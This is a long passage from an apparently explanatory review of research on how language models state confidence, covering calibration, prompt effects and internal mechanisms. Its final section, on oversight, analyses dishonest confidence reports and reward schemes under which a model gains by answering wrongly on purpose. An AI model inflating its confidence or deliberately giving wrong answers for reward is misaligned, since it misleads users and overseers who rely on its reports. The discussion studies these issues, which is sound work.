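The near-zero figure for instruction-tuned models means that combinations of model and task with a higher average token probability did not have higher average stated confidence. Across questions, the correlation between the two measures was 0.172 for instruction-tuned models, slightly above the 0.118 for base models, though the difference could be due to chance. But the instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was further from both their token probabilities and the facts, with an average calibration error of 0.287 compared with 0.191 for base models.

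Stated confidence tended to follow token probability more closely on easier tasks, but with only eight tasks the trend was not statistically reliable. One exception was a task in which models picked the funniest misspelling of a band or film name, where accuracy was fairly low but the correlation was high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stated confidence and token probability may both have reflected how familiar the spelling looked, which would make them agree on wrong answers too.

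### Why a narrow range hides differences

A correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together, so both have to vary, but many of the models hardly varied their scores. The smaller base models mostly answered 8 or 10. Similarly, the stronger models that Dai and Wang tested repeatedly gave the same few round numbers.

A model's stated confidence can follow its token probabilities and still have a low correlation with them because the model uses so few scores. Suppose ten answers have token probabilities evenly spaced from 50% to 95%, and the model gives a 10 to the most likely answer and a 9 to each of the others. It never ranks a less likely answer above a more likely one, but the correlation is only 0.52.

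The larger instruction-tuned models' token probabilities were also often close to 100%. When stated confidence and token probability are both near the top of the scale, most of the remaining variation comes from small, accidental differences.

Changes between model versions fit this explanation. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the scores of the 8-billion-parameter base model became more spread out, and the family's average correlation rose from 0.057 to 0.126. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the scores of the 14-billion-parameter base model became much less spread out, and the average correlation fell from 0.340 to 0.218. Developers changed many other things between those versions, so the spread may not be the cause.

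Varied confidence scores can keep answers in the right order and still be too high or too low, as the lossy-channel account allows. When Zhang and colleagues analysed all their settings together, models with more varied scores had higher correlations, but their scores were further from their token probabilities.

### Free-text answers

For free-text answers, Zhang and colleagues compared semantic entropy with the average confidence score of the five sampled replies. They report results for ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models, each pair a base model and its instruction-tuned version. On trivia questions, the correlation between stated confidence and low entropy averaged 0.19 for the base models and 0.40 for the instruction-tuned models. On questions about a passage of text, the averages were −0.03 and 0.08.

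The trivia result for instruction-tuned models is much stronger than the multiple-choice results. Semantic entropy may match stated confidence better, or trivia questions may vary more in difficulty, which lets both measures vary more.

The prompts may also have weakened the results. The researchers chose the confidence scores in the worked examples at random, so a sample prompt shows sensible answers labelled 10, 1, 0 and 4. A base model continues the pattern it is given, and in these examples the scores were unrelated to the answers. Instruction-tuned models could also rely on the written instruction, which may explain part of their advantage.

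### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

An irrelevant remark shouldn't change a model's stated confidence much if that confidence reflects an internal certainty. Zhang and colleagues put such remarks at the start of the prompt for three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some remarks praised the model ("You are a genius"), some criticised its last answer, and some were nonsense, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

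| Added to the prompt | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Request to match the model's own probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence and lowered its correlation with token probability. Praise had the largest effect. The increase after criticism is hard to explain if the models were responding to the meaning of the remark. Irrelevant remarks had about as much effect as criticism, so some of the effect may come from having any extra text before the question, as when Rodionov and colleagues raised a model's confidence with a passage of Shakespeare.

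The increases are small, at 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10. Praise halved the correlation, which matters more. The remarks contained no information about the questions, so the models had no new evidence to justify higher confidence. Their ratings were already near the top of the scale, and the increases left even less room above them.

Asking the models to make their stated confidence reflect their output probabilities made no significant difference. This may be because a model has no way to look up those probabilities when it writes the number.

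### The same answers in different prompts

Zhang and colleagues read each token probability in the same prompt that asked for the confidence score, while other researchers read it in a different prompt. Kim and Kang changed only the text before each answer and showed that the choice of prompt can reverse the conclusion. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 combinations.

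| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question and an instruction to answer as briefly as possible | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that asked for the answer and its probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. For the same set of answers, it therefore looks much better at picking out wrong ones than token probabilities read after the bare question, but somewhat worse than token probabilities read in the original prompt.

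Calibration changed just as much. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt changed the difference between the two measures' calibration errors by 0.287 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.304. In eight of the 20 combinations, the switch changed which measure was better calibrated, by more than chance could explain. It also changed which measure had the higher AUROC in eight combinations.

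The average calibration error of the token probabilities hardly changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, although the probabilities were almost always too low after the bare question and always too high in the original prompt. High probabilities are closer to the model's actual accuracy when the questions are easy, so the original prompt gave better calibration in eight of the ten combinations where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none of those where it got fewer than half right.

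Most of the change came from the instruction to answer briefly. A likely reason is that chatbots tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The probability that the reply starts with "Canberra" is then low, even if the model would almost always give that answer. When the prompt asks for a short answer, this probability depends less on the model's style and more on which city it would name. Adding the request for a probability had almost no further effect on how well the token probabilities ranked the answers, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the request barely changes those probabilities.

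The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. It was small for four of the five original models when they picked a lettered option instead of writing an answer. Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice results are therefore less exposed to this problem than comparisons that use free-text answers.

Researchers have not settled on one prompt for measuring a model's internal likelihoods. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 published studies and concluded that nine measured the likelihood in a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and six in one that did. For four of the 15, they had to infer the prompt because the paper didn't fully specify it. Some of the disagreement since 2023 may come from the choice of prompt rather than from the models.

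### Whose answer it is

Stated confidence also depends on things other than whether the answer is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested how a model's confidence changes when it sees an answer as its own. The researchers took the options from multiple-choice questions and placed them, one at a time, in a chat message labelled as either the model's or the user's. Then they asked the model how confident it was that the option was right.

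The table shows how much higher confidence was, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The six open models have between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 is a much stronger closed model from OpenAI.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Open models, general knowledge | Open models, maths problems | GPT-5.2, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 15.8 | 19.5 | 7.6 |
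| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Stated phrase | 26.8 | 13.5 | 22.2 |

Calibration got worse as confidence rose, but the effect varied a lot between models. On the general-knowledge questions, stated percentages rose by 35 points for the larger Qwen model and by less than two points for the larger Llama model.

The models were overconfident even about the user's answers. Only one of the four options could be right, so a model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243% for the user's answers, depending on the method, and between 198% and 315% for the model's own.

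This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. The researchers suggest that a model trusts an answer more because it gave that answer. This is partly sensible in ordinary use. If a model gets 70% of four-option questions right, an option it has chosen has a 70% chance of being right, while an option picked at random has a 25% chance. But the multiple-choice test presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, including ones it would never have picked, so the test probably exaggerates the harm. The maths problems are a better guide because the models judged answers they had produced themselves, and both confidence and calibration error still rose.

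Some of the effect may come from the word "your", which appeared only in the prompt about the model's own answer. Either way, a developer can remedy it by showing the model its answer as though the user had supplied it.

Kim and Kang put every answer in the model's own turn and varied only the content. On questions a model had got wrong, its stated confidence in its own wrong answer was 4.4 points higher than in another model's wrong answer, and about the same as in the correct answer. Models therefore seem to state more confidence in an answer when they produced its content, as well as when it appears in their own turn, though the turn has a much larger effect.

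Stated confidence depended more on how an answer was worded than on whether it was right. Trivia answers often have several accepted names, and when Kim and Kang gave models the right answer under the data set's main name, stated confidence was 11.4 points higher than under the first alternative listed. The main name got only 7.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and the alternative name got slightly less than the wrong answer. The models usually used the main name themselves, so they may have been rating how natural an answer looked.

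### Which number is wrong

When a model states 95% confidence in an answer but gives that answer a token probability of 60%, the 60% may be the misleading figure, for several possible reasons. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the model misreported its confidence.

Token probabilities can be badly calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also measured the calibration error of the token probabilities that the six open models gave to answer letters. The error averaged 0.06 in the base versions and 0.22 in the instruction-tuned versions used as chatbots. A stated confidence that perfectly matched the instruction-tuned versions' probabilities would have had the same error.

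Internal likelihoods depend on wording as well as on the claim. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model asked for the first US president might write "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president". If it gives one form a probability of 50%, another 35% and a third 10%, it is 95% certain that the answer is Washington, but no single form has a probability above 50%. Having the model choose among lettered options avoids this problem, and semantic entropy reduces it.

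A token probability is also the probability that a model will write something, which isn't always the probability that it is true. Toney and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts involving chance, such as rolling a six-sided die. Both models always gave a possible result, but their token probabilities differed consistently from the true odds. If a model asked to roll a die writes "4" with a probability of 90%, that figure measures how often it writes "4", not how often a die lands on 4. If the same model says that the chance of a 4 is one in six, it is right regardless of its token probability.

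Different internal measures can give conflicting results. In one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence rose with the token probability of the chosen option in 15 of 16 comparisons. When they used the entropy of the same probabilities, stated confidence rose with the model's uncertainty in 11 of the 16. But for that second test they averaged the model's stated confidence in every option, including those it had rejected. A model that gives one option a 10 and the other three a 0 averages 2.5, while one that gives two options a 7 and the other two a 0 averages 3.5. The second model is less certain but has the higher average, so the odd result may come from the averaging.

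Comparing each measure with the correct answers can show which is more accurate, at least for a given task and prompt. In the six open models, the stated percentage was usually less accurate than the token probability. When these models rated each option separately in the ordinary chat format, the average calibration error was 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for the token probability of "true". Tian and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-4 in 2023, but their questions were different and they used sampled answers instead of token probabilities.

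### The strongest models

Most of the evidence on whether stated confidence matches internal probability comes from small open models, because researchers can read their probabilities. The largest model that Zhang and colleagues compared in this way was Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023. Stronger models may do better. Kim and Kang mention a comparison by Kumar and colleagues (2024) in which stated certainty matched token probability most closely in GPT-4, the strongest model they singled out. In Zhang and colleagues' results, however, larger size improved the match only in base models.

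Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models or model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of them gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included it, but later releases did not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense meant the review as an illustration, and it doesn't cover the newest models.

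Independent tests partly fill the gap, though they compare stated confidence only with whether the answers are correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 closed models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some questions were about mathematics or moving objects. Others asked about things hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a certain day, so the honest response was to guess and state 25% confidence. Doing that on every question would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

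| Who answered | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question, so strong models are not always overconfident. But five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, gave a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80% on nearly every question.

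The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on how good the confidence ratings are, so the human result is better than it looks. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. Its actual ratings improved on that by 0.04. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time. The volunteer's actual ratings improved on that by 0.10, so they were the better guide to which answers to trust. This was one person, with internet access and a minute for each question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

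*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors on proof tasks of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's confidence was fairly well calibrated even though it got only 41% of the tasks right. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating, its confidence and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. That close match didn't carry over to Dai and Wang's general questions, where the same model was right only 85% of the time when it stated 95% confidence.

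More recent models can still be badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models for their confidence from 0 to 100 on a question-answering test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence on these was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. In a harder version of the test, it gave 26 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 60. Of those, 22 had a confidence of 90 or more, so checking only the answers below 90 would have missed them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence levels.

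Newer models' stated confidence may also be more consistent with their verdicts. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged whether one text was faithful to another, and the newer generation was more consistent than the older one. The researchers' own prompts, which spelled out what each confidence level meant, also improved calibration in every model. But the model writes both the verdict and the confidence, so agreement between them doesn't show that either matches an internal likelihood.

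Researchers can test whether a closed model's stated confidence matches its internal likelihoods without seeing its token probabilities. They could ask GPT-5.6 Sol each question 20 times and check whether the answers it rates at 98% recur more often than those it rates at 75%. But it gives so few ratings below 90% that they would need a lot of questions to find enough answers to compare.

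## How a model arrives at the number it states

A model's stated confidence is only loosely related to its token probabilities, so something else must also affect the number. Researchers can look for it by altering the model's activations and checking whether the stated confidence changes. This requires access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes from open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters. In these models, much of the confidence assessment seems to form right after the answer, before the model processes the confidence question. This assessment is better at predicting whether the model will keep its answer than whether the answer is right.

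### Computed on request or stored with the answer

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, from the question and its answer. Or it might assess every answer automatically, store the result and retrieve it when asked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests both accounts, mainly on trivia questions given to the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3.

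The prompt contained a question and Gemma's earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten phrases from "no chance" to "almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:", so the model's next output was the rating. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If those activations contain an assessment that shapes the rating, the model made that assessment before it was asked for one.

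The researchers first tried steering. They averaged the activations for 25 answers with high confidence and subtracted the average for 25 with low confidence. Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. Doing the same at the next token had no effect. If the model computed its confidence only at the end of the prompt, steering at the line break shouldn't have changed it.

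Steering adds a signal from outside, so it doesn't show that the line break normally supplies one. To test this, the researchers hid the answer by replacing its tokens with averages, which dropped Gemma's confidence to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. In the reverse test, they left the answer visible and replaced only the line break's activation with an average. This disrupted some of the ratings, so the model does normally use the signal at the line break.

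The activation at the line break could still be a record of the answer rather than an assessment of it. To check, the researchers transplanted this activation from one question to another. Activations from low-confidence questions lowered the ratings of high-confidence ones, and the reverse transplants raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. These shifts were larger than the disruption from transplants between questions with similar confidence. A record of an unrelated answer might have disrupted the ratings, but it shouldn't have raised them.

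Finally, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of the text. When they kept the final colon from drawing on the question or the answer, only about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. So the model doesn't work out its rating from scratch at the colon. With a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, keeping the colon from drawing on the line break changed up to 21% of ratings.

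These tests don't rule out that the model computes part of its confidence while processing the request. The full prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the final colon, and any of them can draw on the answer. In the tests, 70% of ratings changed when no token after the answer could draw on it, and 40% still changed when only the line break could. Some of the assessment must therefore reach the rating by other routes. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage as the dominant route, not the only one.

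Gemma's prompt also contained its earlier answer and began with a statement that Gemma had given it. That statement might itself trigger an assessment of the answer. The experiment shows that confidence can form before the model is asked to state it, but not that this happens in every ordinary reply.

### Whether the stored signal is more than token probability

The researchers tested whether the stored signal simply summarises how probable the answer's tokens were. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the spread, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. For comparison, Gemma's ratings in one run explained 40% of the variation in its ratings of the same questions in another run.

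Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, instead of just relying on how readily it produced the answer. But the model's stated confidence was worse than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. Some of the extra information in the stored signal must therefore concern something other than correctness.

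### Confidence as a sign of commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Kumaran, suggests that the extra information concerns the model's commitment to its answer. A model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate call. In a third call, it received its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". It had no information about this choice when it rated its confidence.

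Kumaran had four models each answer two sets of multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. He compared how well each measure of confidence predicted correctness and abstention. He had calibrated the token probabilities by adjusting them using separate questions.

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention minus AUROC for correctness, median |
|---|---|---|
| Stated phrase | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
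| Stated number | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

Stated confidence was a better predictor of what the model would do than of whether it was right. Token probability predicted both about equally well. The median for stated confidence excludes one combination, in which the model answered 100 more than 98% of the time.

This gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence is about commitment, because a model that reports its estimate of correctness could produce the same gap. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the model abstains whenever it is below 60%. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness is only 0.72, because some answers rated 90% are wrong and some rated 55% are right.

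Kumaran removed from the stated confidence phrases whatever token probability could predict, then tested what remained. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would predict nothing. He also did the reverse, removing from token probability whatever the stated phrases could predict and testing the remainder.

| What remained | Median AUROC for correctness | Median AUROC for abstention |
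|---|---|---|
| Stated phrase, without the part shared with token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without the part shared with the stated phrase | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Token probability accounts for only part of a model's stated confidence. The rest didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it did predict whether the model would stand by its answer. So a stated 95% shouldn't be read as a 95% chance of being right. Replacing each rating with the accuracy observed at that rating can correct the average level, but it can't remove the part that reflects the model's commitment to its answer.

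The number may still be the model's estimate of being right, but a poor estimate. Someone who sincerely believes something false will rate it highly and refuse to withdraw it, so her confidence will also predict her behaviour better than it predicts whether she is right. Kumaran accepts that the number can count as confidence in this sense. The format may also contribute to the gap. The prompts for the confidence rating and the choice to commit both included the model's previous answer, whereas the token probability was measured as the model answered.

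The result held for reasoning models. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and the thinking mode of Qwen 3 235B on four sets of questions, some of them extremely hard. Stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median gap of 0.16. However, it compared better with token probability than it had in the earlier tests, and predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure both. A reasoning model has usually settled on its final answer before writing it, so the answer's token probability is close to 100% and reveals little about uncertainty earlier in the reasoning. Kumaran measured the probabilities near the end of the reasoning or just after it, and treats them as only a partial reference.

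He also examined activations in Gemma 4 31B just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain. A simple predictor trained on these activations predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. With activations from the end of the question, before the answer options, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the later choice therefore appeared only after the model had read the options and its answer.

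### Whether confidence makes a model abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also led by Kumaran, tested whether confidence causes a model's decisions or only predicts them. It gave models four-option questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. It was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain when its calibrated token probability, measured earlier without the fifth option, was 10 points higher. Knowing the question's difficulty as well added little to predicting whether it would abstain.

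They then steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence while it chose. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. From the low extreme to the high one, right answers rose from about 20 to 50 per 100 questions and wrong ones from about 14 to 43, so the model answered more often but not more accurately.

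The steering evidence is partly circular, though. The researchers found the direction by comparing questions on which Gemma preferred its best answer to abstaining by a wide margin with questions on which the margin was small. A direction found this way may represent willingness to answer as much as confidence, so it isn't surprising that steering along it changed how often the model abstained. Their estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence has the same problem, because they measured that shift partly by the probability the model gave to abstaining.

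Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 avoids this problem. He built the direction from high and low stated confidence, using activations from before the model was told it could abstain, and removed the part it shared with token probability. Pushing the model towards low confidence along this direction still made it abstain more. This is better evidence that the state behind stated confidence also influences whether the model abstains, though it doesn't show that writing the number influences anything.

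Models can also adjust their behaviour when given an explicit confidence threshold. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than a certain percentage confident, and it abstained more often as they raised the percentage. But it was far more cautious than the instruction required. With a threshold of only 46%, it abstained about half the time when its calibrated confidence was 80%. In the earlier tests with penalties for wrong answers, models hardly became more cautious, perhaps because they had to work out the right threshold themselves.

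### Components that inflate the number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence too high. They studied two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers replaced wrong answers with correct ones, leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. They kept the cases where this made the model much less inclined to write a high number, and traced which components were responsible. They measured that inclination as the model's average raw score for six high numbers, from 70 to 99, minus its average for six low ones, from 0 to 30.

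A small part of each model accounted for most of its preference for high numbers. Qwen has more than 500,000 possible connections between its components, and removing the 3,000 most important ones eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference. The most important components were in the middle and late layers. At least eight of Qwen's top ten components for one set of free-answer questions recurred for another set in the same format.

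These components inflate confidence in an answer because the model gave it, and they don't seem to check whether it is true. When Qwen said that Henry Feilden was an architect, for example, the researchers could replace "architect" with the correct answer ("politician"), a synonym for it ("political leader"), a plausible but wrong answer ("priest") or nonsense ("board game"). Across many questions, all four kinds of substitution reduced the preference for high numbers by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 points.

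That finding doesn't apply to everything that shapes a model's confidence. Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In the opposite cases, where it raised confidence, they found a set of components that included none of the original top ten. The models may therefore have some components that respond to the truth and others that inflate confidence in whatever the model has said.

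The researchers also asked Qwen for its confidence in other words and searched for the components again.

| Confidence question | Fall in preference for high numbers | Top ten components shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | 10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | 3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | 3.35 | 6 |

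Qwen has 612 components of the kinds compared, so two random sets of ten would usually share none. Qwen clearly uses the same mechanism with different wordings, but the size of the effect varied threefold. This test covered only one model and one set of questions.

Weakening the ten most important components improved calibration. On one set of questions, the expected calibration error fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to about 0.02 for Llama. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions. An ordinary correction fitted to labelled answers did better than this steering in all four comparisons the researchers report, so the intervention is mainly useful as evidence of where the inflation arises. They also give no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the lower ratings were any better at identifying wrong answers.

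### Thinking before reporting

Podolak and Verma (2025) argue in *Read Your Own Mind* that a model has no reliable confidence to report until it has explored other possible answers. If models instead stored an assessment of each answer, they should be able to report it without further thought. Podolak and Verma gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and controlled how long it reasoned before it gave its answer and confidence. They made it continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. They compared its stated confidence with the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers.

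| Measure of confidence | Fact questions: accuracy | Fact questions: AUROC | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated, after about 220 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, no reasoning | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

The fact questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly changed how many the model got right, but made its confidence a much better indicator of which answers were right. Podolak and Verma argue that this happens because reasoning works like repeated sampling. A model that immediately names Sydney as the capital of Australia has only that answer to go on when it rates its confidence. If it first writes that the capital could be Sydney or Canberra, its rating can reflect the disagreement between the two answers.

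Podolak and Verma also had GPT-4o-mini read DeepSeek's reasoning and predict its final answer. When the reasoning was long, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty identified wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851). They take this as evidence that DeepSeek's confidence comes from the written text and that the model has no hidden certainty it can access directly.

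The second part of that conclusion is too strong. A model that is already uncertain may write more hesitantly, so the text could reveal its uncertainty without causing it. The AUROC of 0.66 on fact questions without reasoning is also better than chance, and Gemma reached 0.71 without reasoning in the experiments on stored confidence. DeepSeek may have done worse because its developers trained it to reason first, so cutting the reasoning short put it in an unfamiliar situation.

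Results from Magistral Small, a reasoning model in the storage experiments, show how both accounts could be partly right. As in Gemma, restoring or transplanting the activation after the model's answer affected its confidence. But replacing that activation with an average made no difference, apparently because the model could get the same information from its reasoning. Information about its eventual rating built up during the reasoning and peaked at the end. A model could therefore store an assessment and keep improving it as it writes out alternatives.

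### Reconciling this with harm from joint prompts

Reasoning and rating in the same reply helped DeepSeek, whereas Miao and Ungar saw signs of interference when a prompt asked for both. The order could explain the difference. Miao and Ungar's prompt asked for the rating before the solution, while DeepSeek reasoned first, so its rating could draw on the alternatives it had considered. A rating given before the answer also can't use an assessment the model forms after answering.

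An experiment could test whether a model's confidence ratings are worse because of when it gives them or because solving a problem interferes with judging the solution. It would compare three ratings on the same questions: one given before the reasoning, one given after it in the same reply, and one given in a separate call that shows the model the same reasoning and answer. If order is the cause, the two later ratings should be about equally good and the early one worse. If interference is the cause, the rating from the separate call should be the best.

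Even if a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better after reasoning, the number isn't necessarily a probability of being right. The reasoning models in Kumaran's study also wrote out their reasoning before rating their answers, and their confidence still predicted commitment better than correctness.

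## Getting honest uncertainty reports from AI systems under oversight

An overseer is the person or program that decides which of a model's answers to accept, check or reject. If stated confidence reflects the model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness, the overseer needs a better number or a way to correct for the flaws in the stated one. The best-tested remedy is to score the model's stated confidence during training against whether its answers are correct. This has greatly improved calibration on familiar kinds of question, usually with little loss of accuracy, but has helped much less on unfamiliar ones.

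### Inaccurate and dishonest reports

A confidence report is inaccurate if it doesn't match how often the answers are right, and dishonest if the model has a different estimate but reports this number because it gets a higher reward. When a model reports 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its estimate may be wrong, or it may be reporting a number it doesn't believe.

The remedy for a wrong confidence report depends on whether the report is honest but inaccurate, or dishonest. If the model keeps making the same honest error, an overseer who has its track record can correct for it, for example by reading 95% as 70%. A dishonest number depends on the model's incentives, so a correction fitted during testing may fail when those incentives change.

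One way to test whether incentives affect a model's reported confidence is to change the consequences of the rating and keep everything else fixed. An experimenter could tell the model on some runs that users will never see answers rated below 80%, and on others that nobody will act on the rating. If confidence is higher in the first case, the model is responding to the incentive, because its evidence about the answer hasn't changed.

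Another test compares the model's stated confidence with its choices. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses five, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 83%. A model that states 95% and still declines to answer is acting on a lower estimate than it reports, if it can work out the threshold. A gap between stated confidence and token probability is weaker evidence of dishonest reporting, because a model that can't accurately read its own uncertainty would show the same gap.

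The limited evidence suggests that errors in models' stated confidence reflect inaccuracy rather than dishonesty. Stated confidence predicted fairly well whether models would stand by their answers, so they mostly acted as if they believed their numbers. But those models had no obvious incentive to report high confidence.

### What different rewards make it best to say

Suppose a model believes its answer has a probability *p* of being right, and it reports *r*. Its expected Brier loss is

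p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The slope of this loss as *r* changes is 2(r − p), so the loss falls until *r* reaches *p* and rises afterwards. The honest report, *r* = *p*, therefore gives the lowest loss.

Now suppose the people rating the model like answers that sound sure, which adds 0.4r to the reward. The slope of the total reward is 0.4 − 2(r − p), so the best report becomes p + 0.2. The model reports a belief of 0.6 as 0.8, which adds 0.04 to its Brier loss and 0.08 to its bonus. An overseer who knew about the bonus could correct most reports by subtracting 0.2. But the model reports every belief of 0.8 or more as 1, so the overseer can't recover the original beliefs from those reports.

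Scoring calibration alone also rewards a model for deliberately giving wrong answers. If the model believes its answer has probability p of being correct and reports p honestly, its expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 0.6. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0% confidence, its loss is zero.

Adding one point for a right answer removes this temptation. With an honest report, the expected reward is

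p − p(1 − p) = p²

This expected reward is never below zero, the reward for the deliberately wrong answer, and it rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and trained models with the reward.

Their proof also covers other scoring rules, as long as being right never adds more to the loss than a right answer earns, whatever the stated confidence. At a stated confidence of 1%, being right instead of wrong adds 0.98 to the Brier loss, which is less than the one point a right answer earns. It adds about 4.6 to the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. This increase grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, so no fixed reward for correctness can always offset it.

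The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns zero in every row, so where the figure is negative, a model can expect more reward for answering wrongly on purpose.

| Reward | 40% chance of being right | 60% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus Brier loss only | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
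| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |

The combined reward never gives a model a reason to be wrong, but under the p² formula it gives little reward for progress on the hardest questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a plain correctness reward, both improvements add 0.1.

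### Whether models learn to answer wrongly

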